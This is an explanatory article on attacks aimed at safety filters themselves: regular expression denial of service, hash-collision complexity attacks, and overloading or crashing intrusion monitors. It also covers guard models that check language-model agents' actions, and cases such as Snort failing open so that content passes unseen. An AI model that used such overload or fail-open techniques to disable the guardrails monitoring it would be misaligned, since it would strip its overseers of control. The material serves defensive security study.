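# Regular expression denial of service and other attacks on safety filters themselves

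## What does it mean to attack a safety filter itself?

A safety filter is a program that inspects a computer system's inputs, outputs or planned actions, and then allows, blocks or changes them. Spam filters do this to email, and a web application firewall (WAF) does it to web requests before they reach an application. An intrusion detection system (IDS) searches network traffic for signs of attack. Developers now also put filters, usually called guardrails, around language models. All these programs have to read text from strangers, some of whom are hostile.

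A safety filter is a program that reads hostile text, and that text can make it fail even if the application behind the filter has no flaws. The best-known example is regular expression denial of service, or ReDoS. A regular expression (a pattern, for short) is a short formula that describes a set of texts to match, and many filters consist largely of patterns. Some patterns can take so long to check against a short text that the whole service becomes unavailable. Other attacks fill a filter's memory, crash it or tamper with its rules.

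### Where the filter sits, and what kind it is

Most filters sit in the path of a request. *PLLuM* (2025), a paper on a family of Polish language models, describes a filter called Guard. It is a proxy, a program that every request passes through on its way to the model and every answer passes through on its way back. Guard can either wait for the complete answer before checking it, or check and send each sentence as it is finished, and the user has to wait for Guard in both modes.

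Agents, which are language models that can click, run code and call other software, also need checks in the middle of a task. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that examine each action an agent proposes, together with the user's task and what the agent has read so far. The filter must return a verdict before each action can proceed, so a long task requires many checks.

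An IDS usually sits outside the path of network traffic. It receives copies of packets, the small units in which networks carry data, and has no part in delivering them. If it is slow, it falls behind and misses packets without users noticing, whereas a slow filter in the path delays everything that passes through it.

The oldest filters apply hand-written rules, many of them patterns, such as one that matches anything shaped like a phone number in a model's output. In *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) surveyed guardrails against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. They say that rules need little computation and are easy to explain, but miss attacks that fit no existing rule. A classifier is a statistical model that learns from examples. It scores a text for harmfulness, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. Classifiers handle new wording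 better than rules do, but they need training data and more computation.

A guard model is a machine-learning model, often a language model, that serves as the filter for another model or agent. The most elaborate guard models read the full context, write out an analysis and end with a verdict, so they take the most computation to run. The distinction between guard models and classifiers is blurry. Zhou and colleagues categorize Meta's Llama Guard as a classifier, while Wang and colleagues categorize it as a filter based on a language model.

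Developers often use a language model as the filter even though it is slower than some alternatives. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) compared four designs for the filter in front of an agent. Searching a store of allowed and forbidden example requests was fastest, but it would have required maintaining a separate store for every agent and tuning the thresholds by hand, so the developers chose a language model. According to Zhou and colleagues, guard models have also become the standard way to approve actions automatically in commercial coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

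To someone trying to disable a filter, the average amount of computation per text matters less than how far a single text can depart from that average. A typical classifier does roughly the same amount of computation for any two texts of equal length, but a pattern matcher or a guard model that writes out its reasoning may do much more for one than for the other.

### Evasion and attacks on the filter's working

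Much research on filters concerns evasion, where harmful content passes as harmless. For example, a spammer misspells a word, or a jailbreak presents its request as part of a story. The filter runs normally but gives the wrong answer. An attack on the filter itself delays or prevents the answer, or makes the filter follow rules that its owner did not choose. In a presentation for NIST, the US standards institute, Vassilev makes a similar distinction for AI systems generally. An "availability breakdown" disrupts timely and reliable access to a model, and an "integrity violation" causes incorrect output. The two distinctions don't match exactly, because someone who rewrites a filter's rules attacks the filter itself but also makes its output incorrect.

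Attacks on a filter's operation and attempts to evade it often work together. In *Attacks on the monitor*, part of a paper on an intrusion detection system named Bro, Paxson (1997) sorted attacks on such systems into overload, crash and subterfuge. Subterfuge is evasion, in which the attacker misleads the monitor about what the traffic means. In an overload attack, as Paxson explains in *Overload attacks*, the attacker burdens the monitor until it can no longer keep up, then carries out an intrusion that the monitor would ordinarily have caught. A crash attack works the same way, except that the monitor stops altogether. An attack on the filter's operation may therefore be only preparation for getting something past it. Such an attack is at least easier to notice afterwards than successful subterfuge, which Paxson says in *Subterfuge attacks* leaves no trace.

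### What the attacker controls

The least access that is useful to an attacker is control of the text that the filter inspects. Anyone who can send an email or a web request has it. If the filter protects an agent, the attacker doesn't need to contact the system at all, because the agent fetches web pages, files and messages from elsewhere, and the filter may inspect text planted in them. Text alone can delay the filter if it takes very long to check, or crash it if it triggers a programming error or uses up the memory.

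An attack on a filter can also cause wrongful blocking. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, described how this happens with an intrusion detection system (IDS) that responds to an attack by cutting off the apparent sender. Sender addresses are often easy to forge, so an attacker can fake an attack that seems to come from the network's own name servers. The IDS, working as designed, can then cut off a service that everybody needs.

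An attacker who can write the pattern is in a stronger position than one who controls only the text. Some services let customers write search patterns or blocking rules, which the service then runs on its own machines. An attacker can use this access to submit a weak pattern instead of having to find one already in use. The attacker can also target pattern compilation, the step that turns the written pattern into the internal form that the matcher runs. Compilation can exhaust memory or crash the program before any text arrives. If many customers share the machine, the delay or crash affects all of them.

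An attacker has the most power over a filter when they control its rules or settings. An outsider may gain this control through configuration injection, which means inserting content into the rules or settings that the filter then applies or executes. The attacker can then block every user, or exempt one sender from inspection, which removes protection against that sender without any visible failure. Some rule languages can also call scripts or outside programs, so controlling the rules may let the attacker run their own code on the filter's machine. The filter's legitimate owner has the same control, so a careless rule update can do as much damage as an intruder.

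Designers also have to guess what the attacker knows. Paxson assumed that attackers could read all of Bro's source code but not the private policy script that each site wrote for itself. That was reasonable for Bro, but the assumption doesn't protect a site that runs a published rule set, because attackers can read those rules too.

### What happens to the traffic when the filter fails

A filter that fails open lets traffic through uninspected, while one that fails closed stops it. Ptacek and Newsham pointed out that an IDS at the side of the network inherently fails open, because traffic continues unmonitored if the IDS crashes. Their example of failing closed is a good firewall, which keeps the network protected when it crashes by leaving it unreachable.

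A filter that fails stale continues with its last working configuration. The network company Cloudflare adopted this approach after a failed update to its bot filter set off a global outage in November 2025. According to the company in May 2026, the filter would now refuse data it could not read and keep using the old configuration, or fail open if none were available. Failing stale helps only against a bad update, because when hostile text slows the filter, the last working configuration is already running.

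Bro used a mixed arrangement. A watchdog timer shut the monitor down if it spent too long on one packet, and a simpler program then recorded the traffic for later study, as Paxson describes in *Crash attacks*. An intruder could escape detection at the time but still leave a record, except during the short gap between the crash and the start of recording. Whether an attacker gains free passage or an outage from a crash depends largely on the failure mode, and operators disagree about which outcome is worse.

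Many known flaws in filters have a numbered entry, called a CVE, in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Entries often include a severity score from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker can use the flaw and how much harm it can do to secrecy, correctness and availability. A score of 7 or above is high, and 9 or above is critical. The basic score doesn't reflect what a particular filter was protecting.

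### Where the idea came from

Systematic discussion of attacks on the filter itself began with network monitors, around the turn of 1998. Paxson knew of no earlier work on attacks aimed at subverting an intrusion detection system, apart from a general discussion of monitors that fail to keep up with heavy load. In January 1998, Ptacek and Newsham argued that a monitor runs out of processor time or memory sooner than the machines it watches, because each machine handles only its own traffic, while the monitor reads all of it and has to track what every machine does with the packets it receives. An attacker could find the monitor's most resource-intensive operation and make it repeat that operation endlessly. Many systems, for example, kept the pieces of a divided packet in a simple ordered list and searched the whole list whenever another piece arrived, so each new piece took longer to process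 than the one before.

Ptacek and Newsham also tested four products, RealSecure, NetRanger, SessionWall-3 and NFR, and report in their abstract that all four were vulnerable to each of the attacks. But the 27 tests they list are baseline checks and tests of how the monitor reconstructs traffic, and none measures denial of service. Although their discussion of denial of service rests on good reasoning about how such systems work, readers can't tell from it how much traffic an attacker would need.

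Crosby and Wallach (2003) named the algorithmic complexity attack and measured its effects in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*. The attack uses input that forces a program's algorithm into its worst case, so that a little traffic causes a great deal of work. Their main target was the hash table, a very common way of storing items so that a program can find them again quickly. A hash function turns each item into a number, which the program uses to choose one of many buckets for the item. With ordinary data, the items spread out across the buckets, and finding one takes about the same short time however many there are.

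If all the items land in one bucket, the table turns into a single long list. Before adding an item, the program compares it with everything already there, so adding *n* different items takes 0 + 1 + ... + (*n* − 1) = *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons. Doubling the number of items therefore takes about four times the work, and 65,536 items take roughly 2.1 billion comparisons. Items practically never all land in one bucket by chance, but an attacker can make it happen if they know the hash function, can choose or predict the items, and can get enough of them into the table.

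Bro met all three conditions. It was open source, its hash function was very simple, and its detector for port scans (attempts to find open services on a machine) stored entries that outsiders could influence. Crosby and Wallach ran Bro on a 450 MHz dual-processor machine with 768 MB of memory, with only the port-scan detector switched on, and sent it packets from a laptop over an otherwise idle network. In an offline run, where Bro could take as long as it needed, about 64,000 random connection requests used 0.86 minutes of processor time. The same number of requests chosen for the attack used 44.50 minutes, including 43.78 in the hash-table code. Bro's speed fell from about 1,200 packets a second to 24.

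On live traffic Bro could not take as long as it needed, and the operating system began to discard packets that Bro had not yet read:

| Rate of attack traffic | Packets sent (thousands) | Packets dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 16 kb/s | 192 | 31% |
| 16 kb/s, in a more damaging order | 128 | 71% |
| 64 kb/s | 320 | 75% |
| 160 kb/s | 320 | 78% |

The attack traffic ran at sixteen kilobits a second, a fraction of what a dial-up modem could carry. According to the abstract, Bro was dropping as much as 71% of its traffic after six minutes, but according to the results section this took under an hour. The later figure is safer for the average, since sending 128,000 packets at that rate takes most of an hour. The losses came in waves, as Bro repeatedly fell behind, dropped nearly everything while it caught up, and then started again with a longer list to search. An intruder who struck while Bro was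 catching up would have had a good chance of passing unseen.

The Bro system in this test was already fragile. Crosby and Wallach note that a flood of random connection requests at 400 kb/s would have overwhelmed it, though the chosen packets needed only one twenty-fifth of that bandwidth to do their damage. But the test system also had more processor time and memory to spare than a production system, which would have had many more detectors switched on.

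Results elsewhere varied widely. In Squid, a program that stores copies of web pages, chosen addresses raised the time for about 143,000 requests only from 10.55 to 14.57 minutes. In the programming language Perl, about 90,000 chosen strings took nearly two hours to store, compared with less than two seconds for strings aimed at a different version's hash function. A bad worst case in the code therefore doesn't guarantee a serious attack, and its effect has to be measured.

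Crosby and Wallach proposed protecting hash tables by having the program pick its hash function at random from a suitable family when it starts, so an outsider cannot work out in advance which items will collide. In their preliminary trials with Perl, one such function changed running times by no more than about 10% in either direction. Pattern matchers are harder to protect because their worst case arises from the pattern and the matching method, which a secret random number does not change. In the extreme form of catastrophic backtracking, the running time can grow exponentially with the length of the text.

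## Why can a short text keep a pattern matcher busy for so long?

A pattern can often fit the same text in many ways. A backtracking engine, the most common kind of matcher, tries these ways one after another. It can stop as soon as one works, but it must try them all before reporting that the text doesn't match. The number of ways can grow much faster than the length of the text.

### Backtracking on a three-character text

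In the examples here, a literal is an ordinary character that matches itself, so `=` matches an equals sign. A dot matches any single character. A star means "zero or more of the item before it", so `a*` matches any run of a's, including an empty one, and `.*` matches any text. Parentheses group items so that a star can repeat them as a unit. For example, `(ab)*` matches ab, abab and so on.

In July 2019 a single new firewall rule took Cloudflare's service down worldwide. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) explains the failure using a simplified core of the rule's pattern, `.*.*=.*`. The pattern matches any text, then any text again, then an equals sign, then any text. Any text containing an equals sign matches, so the second `.*` makes the matcher do more work without changing which texts match.

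Take the text `x=x`. Each star is greedy, which means that it first takes as many characters as it can and gives them back one at a time if the rest of the pattern fails. The engine therefore looks for the equals sign in this order:

| Attempt | First `.*` takes | Second `.*` takes | Next character | Is it an equals sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `x=x` | nothing | none left | no |
| 2 | `x=` | `x` | none left | no |
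| 3 | `x=` | nothing | `x` | no |
| 4 | `x` | `=x` | none left | no |
| 5 | `x` | `=` | `x` | no |
| 6 | `x` | nothing | `=` | yes |

The last `.*` then takes the remaining x, completing the match. Each attempt involves more than one operation, and a Perl debugger counted 23 steps in all. The text `x=xx` took 33 steps and `x=xxx` took 45. With twenty x's after the equals sign, it took 555.

Most of the attempts fail because the first star has already taken the equals sign. Let *k* be the number of x's after the equals sign. If the first star leaves *r* characters, the second star can take all of them, or one fewer, and so on down to none, so the engine makes *r* + 1 attempts. While the first star includes the equals sign, *r* runs from 0 to *k*, which gives 1 + 2 + ... + (*k* + 1) = (*k* + 1)(*k* + 2)/2 failed attempts. When the first star shrinks to the opening x, the second star takes everything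 else and gives it back one character at a time. That adds *k* + 2 attempts, and the last one succeeds.

The total is (*k* + 2)(*k* + 3)/2 attempts, or 6 for `x=x` and 253 for twenty x's. The published step counts grow the same way, and *k*² + 7*k* + 15 gives all four exactly. For large *k*, doubling the number of x's roughly quadruples the work.

### Why failure takes longer than success

Graham-Cumming reports that the engine took 4,067 steps to reject a text of twenty x's with no equals sign. That is more than seven times as many steps as it took on the longest text above, which is two characters longer. One reason is that the engine finds no match, so it cannot stop early. The other is that a match may begin anywhere in a text, so a plain matcher that fails from the first character tries again from the second, then the third, and so on to the end.

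If *m* characters remain after a given starting point, the two stars can divide them in (*m* + 1)(*m* + 2)/2 ways, counting the ways that leave some characters over. Adding this up for every starting point, from *m* = *n* down to *m* = 0, gives

(*n* + 3)(*n* + 2)(*n* + 1)/6

tests for the equals sign in a text of *n* characters. For *n* = 20 this is 1,771, and for *n* = 200 it is 1,373,701. A text ten times as long therefore takes about 776 times the work. At 10,000 characters, which is not unusual for a web request, the count reaches about 167 billion.

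The published figure of 4,067 steps is consistent with this derivation if we count two steps for each of the 1,771 tests, two for each of the 231 combinations of a starting point and a length for the first star, and three for each of the 21 starting points. The same count, with two more steps for completing a match, also gives the four earlier figures.

Real engines have shortcuts that change these counts. Some first scan the text for a character that every match must contain, and would reject twenty x's immediately because there is no equals sign. Others skip the later starting points when a pattern begins with `.*`, because a star that can match anything has already covered them. With a single starting point, the count grows with the square of the text's length instead of the cube, which is probably why *On the Complexity of the Matching Problem of Regular Expressions with Backreferences*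 (Kumabe and Uezato, 2026) describes the Cloudflare pattern as quadratic. The formula describes the plain method and can't predict how long a particular product will take.

Graham-Cumming also tried the pattern with a semicolon at the end, `.*.*=.*;`. The text with twenty x's after the equals sign had taken 555 steps to match the original pattern. It contains no semicolon, so it could not match the new one, and the engine took 5,353 steps to fail. He then replaced the greedy stars with lazy ones, which take as few characters as possible and add more only when they have to. This cut the successful match from 555 steps to 11 but left the failing one at 5,353. Lazy stars change the order in which the engine tries the possibilities, and the order makes no difference if every possibility fails. The slowest texts therefore usually fit most of a pattern and then fail near its end.

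Quadratic growth can be enough to stop a service. Kumabe and Uezato cite the 2016 outage of the programming site Stack Overflow, where a pattern for removing spaces from the ends of a text was applied to a text containing a run of about 20,000 spaces that did not reach the end of the line. The engine checked 20,000 characters from the first space, 19,999 from the second, and so on, for a total of about 200 million checks. The relevant part of the pattern repeats only one item, so the quadratic growth comes entirely from the engine starting again at each space.

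### When every extra letter doubles the work

Patterns such as `(aa*)*b` are far worse. The group `aa*` matches one or more a's, the outer star repeats the group, and a b has to follow. If the text is a run of *n* a's with no b, the engine has to try every way of cutting the run into non-empty groups. Each of the *n* − 1 gaps between neighboring letters either separates two groups or doesn't, so there are 2^(*n* − 1) ways to cut the whole run, or 524,288 for twenty letters. The plain method also tries groups that stop before the last letter, so in total it looks for the b exactly 2^*n* times from the first starting point alone.

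| Letters in the text | Two stars, one starting point | Two stars, every starting point | Ways to cut the text into groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66 | 286 | 512 |
| 20 | 231 | 1,771 | 524,288 |
| 40 | 861 | 12,341 | about 550 billion |
| 200 | 20,301 | 1,373,701 | about 8 × 10^59 |

The first two columns of counts are for `.*.*=.*` on a text without an equals sign. At ten letters, the exponential count is less than twice the cubic one, so a developer who tests a pattern only on short samples may see nothing wrong. At forty letters, a computer still finishes the cubic case almost instantly, but the exponential case takes minutes or hours. An attacker needs only a few dozen characters to cause trouble with an exponential pattern, but usually needs hundreds or thousands with a cubic or quadratic one.

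A star inside a starred group doesn't always have this effect. In the pattern `(ab*)*`, each group must begin with an `a` and can't contain another, so the text `abbab` can only divide into `abb` and `ab`. The slowdown comes from the number of ways the pattern can fit the text, and nested stars are just one way to make that number large.

### Ambiguity separates slow patterns from fast ones

Theorists describe a pattern as an automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state corresponds to a position in the pattern, and each character of the text moves the machine from one state to another. The automaton is nondeterministic if the same character can lead from one state to several others, as happens when either of two stars could match the next x. A path through the states is one way of fitting the pattern to the text, and a text is ambiguous if more than one path accepts it.

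Liu, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Regular Expression Denial of Service Induced by Backreferences*, use three patterns to show how much the number of matching paths can vary. In `a(b*)c`, each matching text has exactly one path. In `a*a*`, the boundary between the two stars can fall anywhere in a run of a's, so the number of paths grows in proportion to the run's length. In `(a|a)*`, the vertical bar means "either of these". Each letter can match either of two identical alternatives, so a run of *n* letters has 2^*n* paths.

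The engine spends most of its time on failures, so the count of paths has to include failed attempts as well as successful ones. The theory therefore adds a state, called a sink, that is reachable from every other state and accepts whatever text remains. Each partial attempt then counts as its own path. For ordinary patterns, the backtracking time is at most a constant multiple of the number of paths in this enlarged automaton.

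Whether growth is polynomial (a fixed power of the text's length, such as its square or cube) or exponential depends on how the loops in the automaton connect. If several loops can read the same characters but come one after another, a match can't return to a loop it has left. The only choice is where to move on to the next loop, and a run of *n* letters has a limited number of places to do so. With *d* such loops in a row, the number of ways to divide the run grows as *n*^*d*. If two different routes lead from a state back to itself and read the same characters, the engine can take either one on every lap, so the number of possibilities multiplies each time and growth is exponential.

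*Analyzing Catastrophic Backtracking Behavior in Practical Regular Expression Matching* (2014) proves that when an ordinary pattern fails to match, the amount of backtracking always grows either polynomially or exponentially with the length of the text. A program can determine which one applies, and the exact power in the polynomial case, in time that grows as the cube of the automaton's size. This analysis builds on polynomial-time tests for ambiguity, such as those in *General Algorithms for Testing the Ambiguity of Finite Automata* (Allauzen, Mohri and Rastogi, 2008). A filter's owner can therefore find many dangerous patterns by analyzing the patterns themselves, without guessing which texts will be slow.

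### Following all the possibilities at once

Pattern matching doesn't require backtracking. In *Regular Expression Search Algorithm* (1968), Thompson criticized earlier methods for backtracking whenever a partial match failed, which made them slow and used a lot of storage. His method reads the text once, from left to right, and keeps a list of every state a match could have reached so far. For each character, it uses the current list to work out the possible next states.

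For `.*.*=.*`, call the three stars states 1, 2 and 3, and call the end of the pattern state 4. Graham-Cumming follows the method through the text `x=x`:

- Before the first character, the list contains states 1 and 2, because the first star may take nothing.
- The first x can belong to either star, so the list remains 1 and 2.
- The equals sign can also belong to either star, so 1 and 2 stay on the list. It can also match the literal `=`, which leads to state 3, and from there to state 4, because the last star may take nothing.
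- The final x changes nothing. State 4 was already on the list after the equals sign, so the matcher could have stopped there.

When the text is twenty x's with no equals sign, the list contains states 1 and 2 after every character. That makes 40 entries in all, compared with 1,771 tests for plain backtracking.

This works because two partial matches in the same state at the same point in the text have the same possible continuations, however they got there, so one list entry can represent both. A backtracking engine ordinarily doesn't record which states it has already tried at each point, so it repeats the same failing work each time it reaches the same state and point by a different route.

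The saving depends on removing duplicates from the list. Thompson warned that in his basic program, the pattern `a*a*a*a*a*a*` makes the list grow enormously after only a few a's in a row, even though the pattern means the same as `a*`. He fixed this by checking whether an entry is already on the list before adding it, so the list can never grow larger than the compiled pattern allows. The program also adds the beginning of the pattern to the list at every character, so it covers all the starting points in a single pass.

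According to Bille, Gørtz and Jessen (2026) in *Regular Expression Matching with Ordered Linear Backreferences*, Thompson's construction turns a pattern of *m* symbols into at most 2*m* states and 4*m* transitions between them, so updating the list takes time proportional to *m*. Checking a text of *n* characters then takes time proportional to *n* × *m*, and storing the list takes memory proportional to *m*. For a fixed pattern, a text twice as long takes only about twice as long to check, whatever it contains, which makes such a matcher a linear-time engine. A very large pattern still makes each character slower to process.

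McIlroy (2019), in *Happy birthday, Ken Thompson!*, recalls a reviewer who dismissed Thompson's method because everybody already knew how to build a deterministic recognizer, which is in only one state at a time and runs in linear time. The reviewer overlooked how much work it can take to build one. Each state of the deterministic machine stands for a list of the original states, and the number of possible lists can grow exponentially with the size of the pattern. Building one can therefore move the long wait from matching the text to compiling the pattern.

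Researchers don't know whether a much faster method than Thompson's exists for all patterns. Earlier work showed that reducing the running time to a smaller power of *n* × *m* would contradict the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard a standard logic problem is. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, but Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the refutation doesn't make the hypothesis's consequences false. The limit on pattern matching also follows from a weaker assumption, the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture, which remains open according to Chukhin (2026) in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*. The guarantee that Thompson's method gives holds whether or not a faster method exists.

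### Why backreferences don't fit this method

Unix tools used Thompson's method by the 1970s, but many later programming languages went back to backtracking. Russ Cox complained in his 2007 article *Regular Expression Matching Can Be Simple And Fast* that the matchers in popular tools were significantly slower than those in many thirty-year-old Unix programs. Liu and colleagues attribute the choice of backtracking to a feature called the backreference, which the engines in Perl, Python, Java and PHP support.

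A backreference requires the text to repeat an earlier part of itself. In `(.*)\1`, the group captures some text, and `\1` matches only an exact copy of it. The pattern can match abab, with ab as the captured part, but it can't match all of abba. No automaton with a fixed number of states can check this for texts of every length, because the captured part can be longer than any fixed memory can hold.

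With backreferences, Thompson's method also can't merge partial matches just because they are at the same place in the pattern. Suppose the pattern is `.*(.*)\1` and the matcher has read `ab`. One partial match may have captured `b`, and another may have captured `ab`. Both are at the same place in the pattern, but the first needs `b` next and the second needs `ab`. The matcher has to track them separately, and the number of possible captures grows with the text.

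Matching with backreferences is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method for it would also solve a large family of problems that have no known efficient method. *Perl Regular Expression Matching is NP-Hard*, on the site Universe of Discourse, collects proofs that turn some of these problems into patterns, including coloring the points of a network with three colors so that no two connected points share one. In those proofs the pattern grows with the problem, but an attacker who controls only the text faces a fixed pattern, which limits how long matching has to take. As Kumabe and Uezato explain, a standard method can match a pattern with *k* captured variables against a text of length *n* in time proportional to *n*^(1 + 2*k*), which is cubic for a single variable.

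Recent algorithms are faster for restricted patterns. *Efficient Matching of Some Fundamental Regular Expressions with Backreferences* (Nogami and Terauchi, 2025) gives a quadratic-time algorithm for patterns with one captured group and one backreference to it. Bille and colleagues' algorithm also runs in roughly quadratic time but allows several groups and repeated references, as long as all references to one group come before the next group and no group or reference is inside a star or an alternative.

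Kumabe and Uezato give a method that takes close to linear time, *n* log² *n*, for patterns that use a backreference at most once in any match. But its constant factor grows exponentially with the fourth power of the pattern's length, so it is a theoretical result rather than a replacement for current engines. They also show that if the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture holds, near-linear time is impossible for backreferences in general, because some patterns with only one variable need essentially quadratic time when they can refer to it any number of times.

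### A single loop can be enough

The usual theory of ambiguity assumes that every move between states takes a fixed amount of time. A backreference breaks this assumption because the engine has to compare the captured text with what follows, character by character. Liu and colleagues examined the consequences for backtracking engines.

Their simplest example is `(a*)\1b`. It has only one loop, and its number of partial paths grows in proportion to the text's length, so a detector that counts paths would report it as safe. Suppose the text is *n* a's with no b. The group first takes all *n* letters and then gives them back one at a time. If it holds more than half of them, the backreference fails at once, because too few letters remain for a copy. Otherwise, if it holds *k* letters, the engine compares *k* letters successfully, looks for the b and fails. These comparisons add up to 1 + 2 +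 ... + *n*/2, and the other work brings the total to *n*²/8 + 7*n*/4. For 2,000 letters this is 503,500 operations from one starting point, although the number of paths is only about 3,000.

Liu and colleagues prove that two conditions must both hold for a backreference to push the running time above the older theory's limit. The captured text must be able to grow with the input, which requires a loop inside the capture group or another backreference that can itself match long text. The number of times the engine evaluates the backreference must also be able to grow with the input, which requires the backreference to come after a loop or inside one.

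These conditions are necessary for slow matching but don't guarantee it. The paper describes three arrangements that do. In one, as in the example, a single loop inside the group both lengthens the captured text and causes the repeated evaluations. In the other two, one loop lengthens the captured text and a second loop, either inside the group or between the group and the backreference, causes the repeated evaluations. The classification leaves out groups that contain backreferences to other groups, so a detector based on it can miss some slow patterns.

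Such a pattern can be hard to repair. Kumabe and Uezato discuss two vulnerabilities, CVE-2017-16114 and CVE-2019-25103, that involve essentially the same pattern with a backreference, which takes cubic time in a backtracking engine. The fix for CVE-2019-25103 simplified the rest of the pattern but kept the backreference, which reduced the time only to quadratic. The fix for CVE-2017-16114 made linear-time matching possible, but the new pattern no longer accepted exactly the same texts. A change like that could cause a filter to miss text it used to catch.

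Liu and colleagues then applied their detector to the rule set of Snort 2, a widely used intrusion detection system. The rule set contained 11,385 different patterns, of which 288 used backreferences, and the detector could process 278 of those. The detector found 45 with one of the slow arrangements, and manual inspection confirmed them all. Thirty of the 45 also contain overlapping loops of the familiar kind, which an older detector can find, although the paper presents all 45 as previously unknown. The other 15 are slow only because of their backreferences, so they are the clearest evidence that older detectors miss some slow patterns.

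The two causes, overlapping loops and backreferences, make each other worse. In tests with Python's matcher, a representative pattern took quadratic time on text that exploited either one and cubic time on text that exploited both. In Snort, two of the rules took 0.6 to 1.2 seconds to check a single packet of about 3,000 characters, although a packet inspector normally has only microseconds. The researchers timed individual matches between two virtual machines on one computer and did not measure how many packets a busy network would lose.

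The researchers used two other rules to get past the filter altogether. Snort's matching engine limits the work it does on each match to prevent runaway backtracking. When a packet used up that limit, Snort failed open by skipping the rule, and malicious content in the same packet passed without an alert.

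## How common are dangerous patterns, and how serious are they in practice?

Snort's slow patterns all came from one rule set, but two studies from 2018 were much broader. One scanned hundreds of thousands of software packages for slow patterns, and the other tested whether live websites were vulnerable to them. Several of the engines that run patterns have changed since then.

### Slow patterns in published packages

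In *The Impact of Regular Expression Denial of Service (ReDoS) in Practice* (2018), Davis, Coghlan and colleagues scanned more than half of npm and more than half of PyPI, the public registries where programmers download ready-made JavaScript and Python code. They extracted every pattern written out in the source code, leaving out those that a program assembles while it runs. Three existing detectors examined each pattern and suggested texts that might be slow to match. The researchers tried these texts on the real JavaScript and Python engines at increasing lengths, and counted a pattern as slow only if a match took more than ten seconds.

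| | npm | PyPI |
|---|---|---|
| Packages scanned | 375,652 | 72,750 |
| Different patterns found | 349,852 | 63,352 |
| Slow patterns | 3,589 (1%) | 704 (1%) |
| Exponential patterns among them | 245 | 41 |
| Packages with a slow pattern | 13,018 (3%) | 705 (1%) |

About three quarters of the slow patterns were quadratic, and most of the rest were cubic. Only about one in 1,500 of all patterns in either registry was exponential, the worst kind.

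Slow patterns spread when developers copy them. One slow pattern for splitting file paths came from Node.js, the usual software for running JavaScript on servers, and appeared in more than 2,000 npm packages. The researchers also traced several slow patterns for checking email addresses to Stack Overflow, where an answer with 1,900 upvotes contained an exponential one.

The true number of slow patterns is probably higher, because the detectors miss some and the scan left out patterns assembled at run time. But the number of vulnerabilities may be much lower, because the researchers did not check, for the sample as a whole, whether an outsider's text could reach the pattern or whether the package ran on a server. They did manually inspect packages with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and reported 284 clear cases to the maintainers, who had fixed 48 by publication.

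Davis's later dissertation, *On the Impact and Defeat of Regular Expression Denial of Service* (2020), puts the share of patterns at risk at up to 10%. The result depends heavily on what researchers count as slow, so this figure doesn't necessarily mean that programmers were writing worse patterns. Bhuiyan, Çakar and colleagues, in *A Literature and Engineering Review of Regular Expression Denial of Service* (2024, revised 2025), examined 35 papers and found no agreed definition. Some papers required a delay of one second, others ten or a hundred. Papers that counted steps instead set limits from 10,000 to ten billion.

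The danger of a pattern also depends on the engine that runs it. Bhuiyan and colleagues took 1,000 patterns that a detector had marked as slow and ran them on older and newer versions of several engines. Exponential matching disappeared in JavaScript and C#, but only with protections that programmers have to switch on. Some of it persisted in Ruby and Java, and Python's standard engine had no built-in protection. A pattern from the 2018 count may therefore be harmless in one program today and still dangerous in another.

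Official records count ReDoS reports but don't show how many of them matter in practice. Bhuiyan and colleagues found about 400 CVE entries for ReDoS in the software of six programming languages from 2014 to 2023. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a public listing that sorts vulnerabilities by type, contains 909 entries for inefficient patterns. That listing isn't limited to six languages, so comparing the two counts wouldn't show how fast reports are growing.

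### Testing live websites without attacking them

A slow pattern in a package endangers a website only if the site applies it to text from visitors. Outsiders usually can't see a site's server code, so Staicu and Pradel (2018) had to guess at it in *Freezing the Web*. They searched 10,000 popular npm packages, and one of the two researchers found 25 previously unknown weaknesses within a couple of days. For eight of these, they worked out how a typical site might use the package and confirmed on their own machines that a single request could cause a long delay.

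Among the million most popular websites, 2,846 announced that they ran Express, a widely used framework for JavaScript servers. The researchers tested these sites with texts of five lengths, which took between a tenth of a second and two seconds to process on their own machines. Sending their slowest texts would have been unethical, since one request in an early trial had seemed to freeze a site for almost a minute. They then compared the response times with those for random text of the same length. A site counted as vulnerable only if the chosen text was reliably slower at all five lengths and the gap grew as the text got longer.

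By this test, 339 sites (12%) were vulnerable, 241 of them because of a single package. Express uses that package by default on every request to check whether the visitor's stored copy of a page is still current. An unknown weakness in one package can therefore expose many sites, though fixing a few packages can also protect many. The 12% applies to sites that identified themselves as running Express in 2018, and it may be too low even for those, because many servers refused the long texts that the test required.

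JavaScript servers are unusually exposed because Node.js handles requests in a single thread, so one slow match holds up every other visitor. Staicu and Pradel tested this on a rented server by sending it 1,000 requests at once, each containing text that was slow to match. Each request needed only about six milliseconds of processor time, but another user waited up to 20 seconds for a reply. The same number of requests without the slow text had no significant effect. A survey that counts only matches of ten seconds or more would have missed this pattern at that length of text.

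### How detectors find slow patterns, and where they go wrong

Static detectors analyze a pattern without running it. The simplest look only at how it is written and warn about features such as nested repetition, where one star is inside another. When Davis and colleagues tested this rule on the npm patterns, 94% of the patterns it flagged were fast, and it caught only 12% of the slow ones. Adding two rules for overlapping parts raised the share of slow patterns caught to 81%, but 91% of the warnings were still false.

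The number of slow patterns a survey finds can depend mostly on its detector. In 2014 the company Liftsecurity scanned 100,000 npm packages with a tool that looks for nested repetition, and found slow patterns in 120 of them (0.12%). Davis and colleagues found them in 3% of packages, about 25 times the rate, largely because their detectors also detected quadratic and cubic patterns.

More careful static detectors turn the pattern into an automaton and look for ambiguity, meaning that the automaton can read the same text in many ways. This is much more accurate, but the automaton is a simplified model of the real engine. The detector can give a false alarm when the engine has a shortcut the model lacks. If the pattern uses a feature the model leaves out, the detector can also miss a real problem, as older detectors did with Snort's backreferences.

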